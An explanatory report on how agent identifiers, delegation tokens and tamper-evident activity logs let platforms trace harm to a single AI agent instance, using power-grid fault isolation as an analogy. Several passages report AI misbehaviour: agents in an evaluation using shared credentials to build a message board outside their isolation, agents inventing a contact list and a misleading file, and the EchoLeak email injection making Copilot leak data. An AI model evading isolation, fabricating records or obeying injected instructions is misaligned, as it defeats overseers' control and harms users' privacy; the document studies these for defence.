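# Agent identifiers and activity logs: finding which AI agent caused harm so that the response can stay local

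## Why does a local response need to know where the fault is?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services with limited human direction. Agents book travel, write and run code, answer customers' emails and reorganise company files. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys and directs it. Platforms are the services that run agents or on which agents act, and they can also restrict the agents that use them. Many copies of the same agent can run at once. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own task, memory and history, and two instances of one agent may behave very differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists user instructions, hijacking by an attacker and malfunction among the reasons.

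When an agent does harm, the platform has to stop it. The more precisely the platform can tell where the harm comes from, the less else it has to stop. Agent identifiers and activity logs could supply that information. An agent identifier is a label bound to one agent instance so that others can recognise it, and an activity log is a record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

Suppose a company has one account with an online file-storage platform. Fifty employees share the account and each directs 20 agents, so 1,000 agent instances sort and archive the files of the company's customers. Then one of them starts deleting those files. If all the agents sign in with the same key (a shared credential), the platform's records show only that the company's account made the deletions. The platform can suspend the account, which ends the deletions but also idles 999 agents that did nothing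 wrong. It could leave those agents running if it knew which instance was responsible and had a way to stop that instance alone.

Ordinary credentials often provide only about this much detail. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that API tokens, the keys that software presents to an online service, usually identify a user or a device, and that user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls shared administrative tokens incompatible with meaningful attribution and recommends a separate credential for every run. The owner of a system that an agent attacks knows even less. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the owner has a record of the requests but can't see the deployment behind them.

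### Noticing, locating and isolating

Stopping the deletions takes three separate steps: noticing the harm, finding the agent, operator or task it comes from, and cutting that source off. A customer's complaint about an empty folder or an alarm set off by an unusually high rate of deletions can alert the platform to the harm, but neither identifies the agent. Locating the source, which engineers call fault location, means matching the deletions to an instance. Isolating it means withdrawing that instance's ability to act, which requires a separate mechanism. If the platform can revoke only the key that all 1,000 agents share, it can't stop the agent responsible without stopping the other 999, even after identifying it correctly.

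Electricity companies have long worked with this division and have some figures on it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers systems that use sensors to locate a damaged stretch of line, open the switches on either side of it, and reconnect the healthy stretches through neighbouring lines. Across 266 of these operations between April 2013 and March 2014, the utilities estimated that the systems cut the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% on average, compared with having no such system. The reduction was about 55% where switching was automatic and about 35% where a control-room operator had to approve it. Automatic operations typically took less than a minute, and approved ones took five minutes or more. Some of the difference in reductions may arise because only interruptions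 longer than five minutes were counted. An agent platform likewise needs to know where the fault is while it can still prevent some of the harm.

### How relays find a fault

The most common serious fault in a power network is a short circuit. A relay measures electrical quantities and signals a circuit breaker to open when they are abnormal. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying* explains that engineers divide the network into zones, one around each generator, transformer or line, with breakers at the edges. Under the principle of selectivity, a fault should open only the breakers of its own zone, so that everyone else keeps their supply.

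The simplest relay, an overcurrent relay, opens the breaker when the current exceeds a set value. A high current is a sign that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to where the fault is, because the current depends on other things too. The textbook page *Distance 21 Protection* shows how this goes wrong when generators drop out. Suppose a 10,000-volt source with an internal impedance (opposition to current) of 1 ohm feeds a line of 4 ohms, and treat the impedances as simple resistances. A short circuit at the far end of the line draws 10,000 / (1 + 4) = 2,000 amperes. A short circuit in equipment beyond the line, 6 ohms from the source, draws 10,000 / (1 + 6), or about 1,430 amperes. An engineer might therefore set the line's relay to trip at 1,800 amperes and leave faults beyond the line to the breakers there. If a few generators then go off-line and the internal impedance rises to 3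 ohms, a short circuit at the far end of the line draws only 10,000 / (3 + 4), or about 1,430 amperes. That is the same current the fault beyond the line drew before, so the relay does not trip.

A distance relay avoids this problem by measuring voltage as well as current. Voltage divided by current gives the impedance between the relay and the fault. In the example, that is 4 ohms for the fault at the end of the line and 6 ohms for the fault beyond it, however many generators are running, so a relay that trips below 5 ohms will trip for the first fault and not the second. A differential relay compares the current entering a zone with the current leaving it. The two must balance if nothing inside is wrong, so the relay acts on any difference. This shows that the fault is inside the zone, but not how far away it is, and ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* notes that the devices at the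 two ends of a line need a communication channel between them. Blackburn and Domin's *Protection Fundamentals* nevertheless rates differential relaying the best protection technique of the past half-century and more.

An alarm on the company's account resembles the overcurrent relay. It measures only the total, so it can't distinguish one agent deleting a thousand files in a minute from a thousand agents deleting one file each. Records of each instance's inputs and outputs are closer to the differential relay. If an agent was told to archive a folder and issued a command to delete it, the fault probably arose in that agent. If another agent told it to delete the folder, the search moves back to that other agent.

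Power networks have backup protection in case the breaker nearest a fault fails to open. After a short delay, it opens other breakers further away. *Advances in Breaker-Failure Protection* (Altuve, Thompson and Mooney, 2006) describes a case in which the breaker at one end of a faulty line fails to open. Breakers at distant substations can clear the fault, but they also cut off customers on healthy lines. These remote backups typically take more than 300 milliseconds, and the outermost zone of a distance relay takes around 800 milliseconds to a second. Backup breakers in the same substation are faster and more selective. GE Vernova regards the larger outage as unavoidable if the backup is to be independent of whatever disabled the main protection.

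Suspending the whole account is a backup of this sort. It works without knowing which agent is at fault, and it would be unwise to give it up, but a narrower response should come first, as it does by design in a power network. On a platform where 1,000 agents share a key, suspending the account is the first response because it is the only one available.

### The ladder of scopes

The scope of a response is how much it restricts. The table lists seven scopes from narrowest to widest. For each scope, it gives the minimum a platform must know to act and the effect on the company's 1,000 agents, assuming each agent works alone on one task.

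| Scope | What the platform stops | Least information needed | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One action, such as a single delete command | That this action is harmful, before it takes effect | No agent idle |
| Task | One job, across all the agents working on it | Which task the action belongs to | 1 agent loses its job |
| Agent instance | One running copy | Which instance acted | 1 idle, none of them innocent |
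| User | All the agents that one person directs | On whose behalf the agent acted | 20 idle, 19 innocent |
| Account | Everything under one account | Which account the action came through | 1,000 idle, 999 innocent |
| Platform | All agents on the service | That some agent on the service is doing harm | 1,000 idle, plus every other customer's agents |
| Ecosystem | Agents of some kind across many services | Which kind to restrict, and which services must join in | As above, plus agents elsewhere |

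A wider response requires less information about the fault but affects more innocent agents. The benefit of narrowing the response varies greatly from step to step. Limiting it to one user instead of the whole account spares 980 of the 999 innocent agents, and the platform needs only a separate login for each employee to do this, with no agent identifier. An instance-level identifier would spare the remaining 19. If one employee directed all 1,000 agents, limiting the response to that user would spare none of them, and the platform would have to tell instances apart to spare any.

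There is no standard ladder of this kind. The closest is Chan and colleagues' list of how specific an AI system's incident history could be: it could cover one instance, all instances that share some property, a user, a type of party, one version of a system, or several versions. Instances that share a property don't correspond to any single rung in the table, since agents given the same bad instruction may belong to many users and accounts.

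Knowing only that an agent was involved, and not which one, can still help limit the response. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) allows for identifiers that show only this much, which is enough to treat agents differently from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent channel for this purpose, a separate route for agent traffic into a service. The provider could shut this channel during an incident while people kept using their own. The company's 50 employees would keep access to their files while all 1,000 agents were halted.

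A response can also be too narrow. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a small smart-home service, where a planning agent handed out a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and sent faulty commands to a desk lamp, while an unrelated automation agent ran two other devices. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output prevented every faulty command. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the planner's output still let through 13 more faulty commands per run, the same number as with no response. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the 10 commands that the automation agent should have sent. The paper's own system traced which agents had used the corrupted schedule, and it blocked every faulty command while letting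 through all 10 good ones.

These are averages over five runs on a testbed that the system's designers built, with every message and action passing through software they controlled. The design also assumes that the fault's origin is known, although a separate procedure narrows down the candidates when only a symptom is known. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much it helps to know where a fault is than of how easy it is to find. It also implies that, in the file-storage company's case, the platform may need to identify more than one agent. If the deleting agent had already sent three others a list of folders to clear, stopping it would leave those three still deleting files.

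### The comparison with process IDs

Chan and colleagues argue for agent identifiers by comparing them to process IDs, which let an operating system monitor running programs and restrict their resources. Similarly, they write, "an ID could enable interventions on the agents that are causing harm". The paper is a catalogue of research directions, and this idea is a proposal to test.

A process is a running copy of a program, and the operating system gives each one a number. If a computer becomes very slow, its administrator can list the processes, see that number 4127 is using all the memory, and end it. The other programs keep running, including other copies of the same one. *Quine* (2026) describes a system that runs each AI agent this way, as an ordinary operating-system process, so the process ID identifies the agent and no other label is needed.

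The arrangement depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which issues process IDs, keeps processes out of each other's memory and can end any of them. But a process ID is unique only within one system and only while the process exists, and no single kernel manages an agent that works across a storage service, an email provider and a payment company. Chan and colleagues point out that current access tokens cannot link an agent's activity across different services, or link the activity of sub-agents to the agent that created them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) also contrasts the static identity of a process with that of an agent, whose goal, model and skills can change as it runs. An administrator who stops "the same" agent an hour later may be stopping something that behaves quite differently, so people need to settle exactly what an identifier should identify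 before they rely on it.

### Where agents differ from wires

A distance relay can locate a fault because the line is fixed and engineers know its impedance in advance, so the relay can compare its measurement with that figure. Agents, by contrast, can start other agents, appear on another service or work through several accounts. Chan and colleagues give the example of an instance that runs an influence campaign by creating many descendants, each aimed at one person. Unless the descendants' identifiers link back to the original, an investigator sees many seemingly unrelated agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a single agent that maintains many apparently independent accounts, so suspending one account does little to isolate the agent.

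Unlike a short circuit, which ends when the right breakers open, harm from AI agents may continue after the right agents are stopped. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared credentials to set up a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that the experiments were halted and the board wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages. Stopping the original agents had not removed whatever led them to build the first board.

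Distance relays make errors in locating faults, but none of the causes ABB lists is deliberate. They include resistance at the fault itself, parallel lines and inaccurate line data. An agent's label, however, can be wrong because someone falsified it. Chan and colleagues warn that when a request to a service carries only an AI system's name as text, any attacker can copy it.

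## What is an agent identifier, and what should it identify?

Chan and colleagues propose giving every instance of an AI system an ID, made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters, which can be random because it only has to distinguish the instance from all others. The attributes are anything that people dealing with the instance might need to know, such as which company runs it, how it did in safety tests, what incidents it has been involved in and which other instances it has created. An ID can contain this information or link to it, just as an aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its maintenance records.

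The instance sends its ID with each request to a service. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent visits search engines, shops and discussion forums to find recommendations, then malfunctions and starts spamming the forums. Each forum can block the agent by its ID and notify the platform that runs it. The platform receives several complaints about the same ID, investigates that instance and shuts it down if necessary. Without the ID, a forum could revoke the agent's key, but the agent could move on to new services.

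The scenario is hypothetical, and Chan and colleagues point out that the platform might ignore the complaints. An attentive user might also stop the agent even if it had no ID. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They think services should still admit agents that have no ID, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make.

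### What a label can name

An instance is only one of the things a label could name. The table lists six, with the response that each makes possible.

| What the label names | What a platform can do with it | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Warn the developer, or restrict every agent that runs on the model | Different companies' agents that use the same model |
| Agent build (one version of an agent, with its model, instructions and tools) | Withdraw a faulty version | Healthy and faulty copies of that version |
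| Agent instance | Stop one running copy | Harmful and harmless tasks that the copy is working on |
| Task | Cancel one job, across all the agents working on it | The agent that caused the harm and the others on the job |
| End user | Contact or restrict one person | The agents that this person directs |
| Operator | Contact or suspend the organisation responsible | The users and agents within the organisation |

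Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. They define a system as a model together with the software that runs it, so the first part changes whenever the model does. Including the system is useful because it is sometimes better to act on a whole system than on a single instance. Suppose an update causes all 1,000 of the file-storage customer's agents to start deleting files. With only instance identifiers, the platform would have to find and stop the agents one at a time. If the identifiers also show which build each agent runs, the platform can stop all those on the updated build together and leave any on the previous build working.

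A platform may therefore want several labels on the same request, but each one can reveal something about the user. Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure. Even then, they suggest that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see it. The platform running the agent could instead keep a private database linking each ID to a user account. Other services could then report a harmful agent without learning whose it was, although an attacker could steal the database or a government could demand it.

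### Why existing labels fall short

An IP address identifies a connection to a network. Many agents in one data centre can share an address, and an agent that moves to another machine may get a new one. Addresses can still help an investigation. In another of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, the police look for the source of scam phone calls that agents are making. They could trace the agents' IP addresses through internet providers, but this could take extra time and perhaps require a warrant. Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs would speed up this investigation, though it might be possible without them.

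An API key may not reliably identify even the user or device behind it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards agency, points out that anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. User accounts have a similar weakness when people give agents their passwords or run agents on their computers under their own logins. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, and suspending the account locks out both.

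OAuth 2.0 is a more careful arrangement that lets a user give an application limited access without handing over a password. A calendar application that reads a user's flight bookings from an airline's website probably uses it. When the user approves the request, an authorisation server issues the application a token with limited permissions. But the server recognises the application by a client ID, which it assigns at registration. If the company in the file-storage example registers its filing agent once and starts 1,000 copies, they all have the same client ID. Issuing each copy a separate token would distinguish them only if the server also recorded which copy received which token.

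### Local and global identifiers

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) distinguishes local from global identifiers. A local identifier tells an instance apart from others within one domain, such as a company's computer system, and may mean nothing elsewhere. An OAuth client ID is local. A global identifier refers to the same agent from anywhere on the internet.

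Suppose the company's own system labels the agent that deletes files as number 0417. Other customers of the storage platform may also have an agent 0417, so the company could form a global identifier by adding its internet domain name to the number. When the platform reports this identifier, the domain name identifies the company, which can then look up the instance in its directory, confirm that it exists and stop it. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed an "Agent Name Service" based on them, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). This method depends on an accurate directory. If the company reuses 0417 after an agent finishes, a late report may lead it to stop the wrong agent.

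A permanent global identifier also lets services track an agent, and through it a user, much as cookies track people across websites. South and colleagues note that an issuer can prevent this by giving an agent a different identifier for each service. But if the agent then causes harm on two services, each sees what appears to be a separate agent. They need the issuer to connect the two, so finding the source would depend on how quickly the issuer responds.

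### Short-lived agents, copies and sub-agents

Some agents exist for only a few seconds, and NIST recommends that their credentials, the secrets or tokens they use to gain access, be short-lived too. The identifier has to last longer. If a customer notices missing files a week after the agent has finished, the platform still needs to look up which agent it was. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain available, but suggest that it could depend on storage costs and the field of use. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task.

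It is easy to copy an agent along with everything it has seen. Chan and colleagues would give each resulting branch its own identifier and link it to the common ancestor, because the branches can then behave independently. A platform responding to harm also needs to know when the split happened. Suppose an agent splits into two at noon and one branch starts deleting files at 2 p.m. If the instruction that caused this arrived at 11 a.m., the other branch has it too, and the platform should pause both. If it arrived at 1 p.m., the other branch is probably safe to leave running.

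When several instances combine into a new one, the new instance should have its own identifier with links to the originals, since the originals may continue to run separately. A system that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, should have a new system identifier that links to the old one.

It is less clear whether an agent that resumes from a saved state should keep its old identifier. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should, because its past incidents may help explain its behaviour, but a new identifier linked to the old one would also preserve this information. Neither approach works if the user pastes the old conversation into a new instance. The platform could look for such cases by comparing the inputs of a user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. Their basic definition of an instance, a user plus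 a history of interaction, also leaves out memory. If 50 agents read from the same memory file, a harmful note in it can affect all of them even though none is a copy of another.

Sub-agents, which other agents create to do part of a task, need links as well. In the scam-call scenario, one agent creates many sub-agents, possibly on several companies' platforms, and each makes calls through a telephone service. The service records the sub-agent's ID with every call. The police take these IDs to the platforms and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. This requires every platform involved to issue IDs and record the links, and some won't be able to. For example, if a user's own software combines the outputs of two instances, the platform running them may not know that a third system exists.

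### Authenticated delegation

An identifier distinguishes an agent but doesn't show who authorised it or what it may do. South and colleagues propose to add this through authenticated delegation. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions. The scheme extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which an organisation called an OpenID Provider checks who someone is and vouches for them to other services. It works as follows:

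1. The user signs in to the OpenID Provider, which issues and signs a user ID token. This is the same token that people already use in everyday logins.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives an agent-ID token, which contains its identifier and possibly other information, such as its capabilities and its relationships to other AI systems.
3. The user issues and signs a delegation token. This refers to both of the other tokens, for example by including a hash of each, a short code computed from the token that changes if anyone alters it. It also sets out what the agent may do, and either when the permission expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.
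4. The agent presents its credentials to a service. The service checks the user's signature, confirms that the user ID and agent-ID tokens are valid, and checks that the permission is still in force and covers the requested action.

The delegation token binds one user to one agent and states the agent's permissions. A user with 20 agents can issue 20 tokens and revoke one without affecting the other 19. This isolates a single instance only if the user registers each instance separately. South and colleagues suggest that a vendor could do this automatically whenever someone creates an agent.

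An agent may also need to check an agent from a different provider. It then asks that provider to validate the other agent's tokens, and the two providers confirm each other's records.

### A chain of three grants

South and colleagues also discuss how an agent could pass its limits on to a second agent, but they don't work through a longer chain or how to revoke one part of it. The following hypothetical example extends their scheme to three grants.

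Maria, one of the company's 50 employees, directs 20 agents. She asks a planning agent to tidy the company's 2025 files and grants it permission to move and delete them until 6 p.m. The planner grants an archiving agent permission to move and delete the files from January to June, until 3 p.m. The archiver grants a cleaning agent permission to delete files from March, until 1 p.m. The planner also grants separate permissions to an indexing agent. Maria grants permissions directly to her other 16 agents.

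Each grant contains the giver's and receiver's identifiers, the permissions and the expiry time, and is signed by the giver. The planner's and archiver's grants also contain a hash of the previous grant. When the cleaner asks the storage platform to delete a file from March, it presents all three grants along with the ID tokens they refer to. The platform checks that Maria signed the grant to the planner, the planner signed the grant to the archiver, and the archiver signed the grant to the cleaner. It also checks that no agent passed on more permission than it had, that all three grants are still in force, and that the request comes from the cleaner. If every check succeeds, the platform deletes the file.

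Now suppose the cleaner starts deleting files that the company needs. The response depends on where the fault is:

| Grant that the giver revokes | Agents that lose permission | Maria's agents that keep working |
|---|---|---|
| The archiver's grant to the cleaner | Cleaner | 19 |
| The planner's grant to the archiver | Archiver and cleaner | 18 |
| Maria's grant to the planner | Planner, archiver, cleaner and indexer | 16 |

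The company's other 980 agents keep running in every case. If the cleaner misread a correct instruction, revoking the cleaner's grant is enough. If the archiver gave it a bad instruction, the archiver could create another cleaner and give it the same instruction, so someone has to revoke the archiver's grant instead. The chain shows who authorised the cleaner, but finding out what the archiver told it requires an activity log. Maria and the platform would also need to be able to revoke any grant in the chain, so that the party at fault is never the only one who can.

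Revocation takes effect only when the platform checks for it. If the platform checks every five minutes, a cleaner that deletes 1,000 files a minute could delete up to 5,000 more after the revocation. Checking at every request would avoid this but add work. The full procedure from South and colleagues involves a similar trade-off. It may require a separate sign-in for each service, which slows agents down, while presenting only the delegation token is faster but gives weaker assurance that the token is still valid. Revocation also fails to stop the cleaner if it has another way in, such as Maria's password.

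The permissions in this example are easy to enforce because they concern particular folders. An instruction such as "delete only unimportant files" would be much harder to check. South and colleagues therefore recommend precise, machine-readable rules that limit which resources an agent can use. An AI model can translate a user's plain-language instructions into such rules, but the translation may be wrong, so they want the user to review it. Their paper describes a design with illustrative uses, so it doesn't establish how well the scheme would work during an incident.

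### NIST's guidance and commercial products

NIST has so far mostly set out the problem, not settled it. Booth and colleagues wrote their concept paper for a possible project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. They ask what an agent's identity should contain, how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and how organisations can trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. They list existing standards that might help, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received over 600 formal responses.

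NIST has also collected comments on the security of AI agents through a separate request. The Technology Policy Institute lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those favouring a unique, verifiable credential for agents, with limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of these organisations have an interest in the answer, since Okta sells identity products and the OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect. In its filing, the OpenID Foundation (2026) argues that current practice in AI often violates basic security principles, and that NIST can't answer its questions about agent security without considering how to attribute agents' actions to those responsible.

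In NIST's August post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo take a firmer position than the concept paper. They reject shared credentials in all contexts and want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. They mention several standards that could support this, including Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them at each step, as in Maria's example. In late 2026 the NCCoE was still inviting comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), summarizes the responses to the concept paper. The practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned as the main product is still to come.

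Fisher and Galluzzo report that many vendors are building registries, credentials and delegation systems for agents. They don't specify which products give each running copy of an agent its own identity and which give all copies the same one. In a comment below the post, the software maker Atsign claims that each agent in its system creates its own key and has a name under the person it works for, so that logs distinguish Alice from Alice's agent. Atsign doesn't say whether two copies of Alice's agent would have different names. A company choosing a product could check whether it treats copies separately by starting two copies of the same agent and trying to revoke the access of only one.

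NIST's project would help the company in the file-storage example more than the storage platform. Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to agents within an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Later work may cover external agents from untrusted sources. Fisher and Galluzzo also regard consumers' agents as the harder case, because a business has little or no control over how such an agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would bind an agent to its user.

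## What must an activity log record to trace harm to its source?

An identifier can show which agent made a request, but an investigator needs the agent's activity log to find out why. *Visibility into AI Agents* made an early and detailed case for these logs in 2024, mainly as a way to attribute harm after an incident. It proposes that both the platform running an agent and the providers of the tools it uses keep logs. The platform can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The provider of a tool, such as an airline's booking website, sees only the requests that reach the tool and its own replies. Tracing harm often requires both logs, because the harm may show up in the tool provider's log while its cause appears only in the platform's.

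The paper does not settle how much to record. A platform could keep only summaries or samples of an agent's activity, or it could record everything, which may be appropriate where the risks are high. The paper also warns that nobody has a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent. More recent work is more specific about what to log, partly because of sub-agents.

### What each entry should contain

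In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want logs to show what caused an incident as well as which agent was involved. They divide the causes into faults in how developers built the system, the conditions the agent was working in, and errors the agent made in handling its task. To tell these apart, they would record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the AI model and the software that assembles its instructions, filters its outputs and passes its requests to tools. Each entry would also include the time, the location, anonymised user and session identifiers, and an identifier for the model or component.

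When agents work together, the information needed to reconstruct an incident is spread across several of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, recommends execution-chain logging, which means recording each agent's actions, intermediate outputs and changes of state, along with every message that passes work to another agent. It also recommends giving each instance its own identifier, so that investigators can tell apart otherwise identical sub-agents.

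The table combines these requirements and adds the permission behind each action.

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | Which running copy acted |
| Task | Which job the action was part of, and which other agents worked on it |
| Operator and user | Who directed the agent, and whom to contact |
| Parent agent | Which agent started or instructed this one |
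| Time | What happened before and after the action |
| Tool call and result | Exactly what the agent asked for, and what the tool did |
| Permission in force | Whether anyone had authorised the action, and who |
| Inputs read | What the agent had seen before it acted |

An activity log needs to record the details of each tool call. An entry that records only "refund issued" looks the same whether the refund was correct or a hundred times too large. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum set of log fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

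An entry should also identify the permission that the agent used. In the earlier example of Maria's file-cleaning agents, the storage platform would log the three grants that the cleaner presented with each deletion. Otherwise, an investigator who looked the next day would find that all three had expired and might not know whether they had been valid when the files were deleted. Ezell and colleagues also propose recording how an agent got access to a tool, such as with the user's password, the developer's key or an account the agent created.

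Inputs are probably the bulkiest field, but a log that kept only the messages agents send each other would miss errors that spread through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which several AI agents, with their own computers and a shared file system, were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested that it was an export of the list. Other agents came across the file and treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the contacts. Because the error spread through the file system and not through messages, an investigator would need to know which files each agent had read and who had created them.

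Inputs matter just as much when an attacker is involved. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories don't explain exactly how and why Copilot complied. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, though they caution that this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

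Neither paper tests these recommendations on real incidents. How accurately people or software can find the agent at fault from a good log is a separate question.

### When a correct entry names only an account

A log entry can be accurate and still not identify an agent. Zhao gives an invented teaching example in which a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's own log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's entry is correct in each case, because the email did come from that account.

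To record who sent the email, the gateway has to receive something that distinguishes the senders. More detail about the email itself, such as its exact size or the time to the millisecond, wouldn't identify the sender. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which piece of software (client) sent each email. This could distinguish the agent from a person, but probably not one copy of the agent from another if all the copies share a client ID.

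Reid and colleagues describe related failures in which investigators know which agent acted but can't connect it to anyone responsible. The agent may use an account that several people share. It may serve many people, with no record of whose task it was doing. Or the organisation may never have linked the agent's identifier to an owner. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can fix all of these failures.

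### Tracing a refund

This hypothetical example shows how the fields work together. An online shop has 12 service agents, and four employees each direct three of them. The service agents pass refunds to 30 refund agents, which use a refund tool to send requests to a payment company. All the requests go through the shop's single account.

The payment company refunds €480 to a customer whom the shop owed €4.80. The four relevant log entries are shown here from latest to earliest.

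| Who wrote the entry | Time | What the entry shows | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | 14:03:09 | €480 refunded on order 881 from the shop's account | Request 552 |
| Refund tool | 14:03:08 | Request 552, for €480 | Refund agent R-17 |
| Refund agent R-17 | 14:03:06 | Received message 31, "refund €480", and made request 552 | Service agent S-4 |
| Service agent S-4 | 14:03:02 | Received "refund €4.80" from Dana, an employee, and sent message 31, "refund €480" | Dana's request |

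The payment company's entry names only the shop's account, so on its own it would justify suspending the account and all 42 agents. The request number leads to the refund tool's entry, which identifies R-17. But R-17 was instructed to refund €480 and did so, whereas S-4 received €4.80 and passed on €480, so the error arose at S-4. A differential relay also works by comparing what goes in with what comes out. The shop can pause S-4 and leave the other 41 agents working. If it stopped at the refund tool's entry, it would pause R-17, and S-4 could send its next mistake to another refund agent.

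If the logs of R-17 and S-4 lacked the parent link, meaning the message number and which agents sent and received it, the trace would reach R-17 and show that the error came from further back, but any of the 12 service agents could have sent the instruction. An investigator could search their logs for order 881, which would work here because only S-4 handled the order. The search might not work if two service agents had handled it, and S-4 could make more mistakes in the meantime.

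**Without the timestamps,** the links still lead to Dana. But suppose S-4 noticed its error and sent R-17 a correction. If the correction arrived after the refund, only S-4 is at fault. If it arrived before, R-17 ignored it and may be faulty too. With no record of the order of events, the shop would have to pause both agents to be safe. Inaccurate clocks can cause the same problem. If S-4 logged the correction at 14:03:10 but its clock was five seconds fast, it sent the correction at 14:03:05, before R-17 made the request.

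**Without the instance field**, the entries show only "a refund agent" and "a service agent". The request and message numbers still connect them, so an investigator can see that a service agent turned €4.80 into €480, but not which one. Dana's name narrows the search to the three service agents she directs. The shop could pause those three, even though two of them didn't cause the error. If the log didn't include the user either, the shop would have to pause all 12 service agents.

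A task number on all four entries would make up for some of these losses. Even without the parent link, it would connect R-17's entry directly to S-4's. It makes sense to record overlapping fields, since an investigator can't know in advance which one will be missing.

### Tamper-evident logs

The refund trace is reliable only if nobody has changed the entries. If someone edited S-4's entry so that message 31 read "refund €4.80", R-17 would appear to have made the error. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, computed from the previous entry. If anyone alters that previous entry, its hash no longer matches the recorded one.

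*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a system that authorises agents' actions, works this way. For entry number *n*, it computes

hash(*n*) = SHA-256(hash(*n* − 1), *n*, contents of entry *n*)

where SHA-256 is a standard method of computing hashes. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 51. If they delete entry 50, the numbering has a gap. The system can recompute the whole chain and report the first place where it breaks.

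Someone who controls the entire log can defeat hash chaining by editing an entry and recomputing every hash after it, which leaves the new chain consistent. The remedy in *aiAuthZ* is to copy the latest hash regularly to a place where nobody can change it, so that a rewritten chain won't match the copy. This protects only the entries made before the last copy, so an operator that copies the hash once a day could still lose or rewrite up to a day's entries without detection. Who holds the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the same organisation runs the log and everything that protects it, others still have to trust that organisation.

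*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) gives each agent its own hash chain of records. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is a proposed set of rules for how agents communicate. Each record contains identifiers for the agent, its owner, the request and the response, and for the task and the action where they apply. It can also point to the decision that authorised the action. The agent signs the record, and the hash of the signed record becomes its "Audit-ID". The agent's next record must include this Audit-ID. The agent's first record has 64 zeros instead.

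Each agent has its own chain, and the draft links the chains. When an action follows from something another agent did, the record must cite the other agent's identifier and the Audit-ID of the relevant record. In the refund example, R-17's record would cite S-4's record of sending message 31. The citation would supply the parent link and make S-4's record harder to change, because a new version would no longer match the hash that R-17 had stored.

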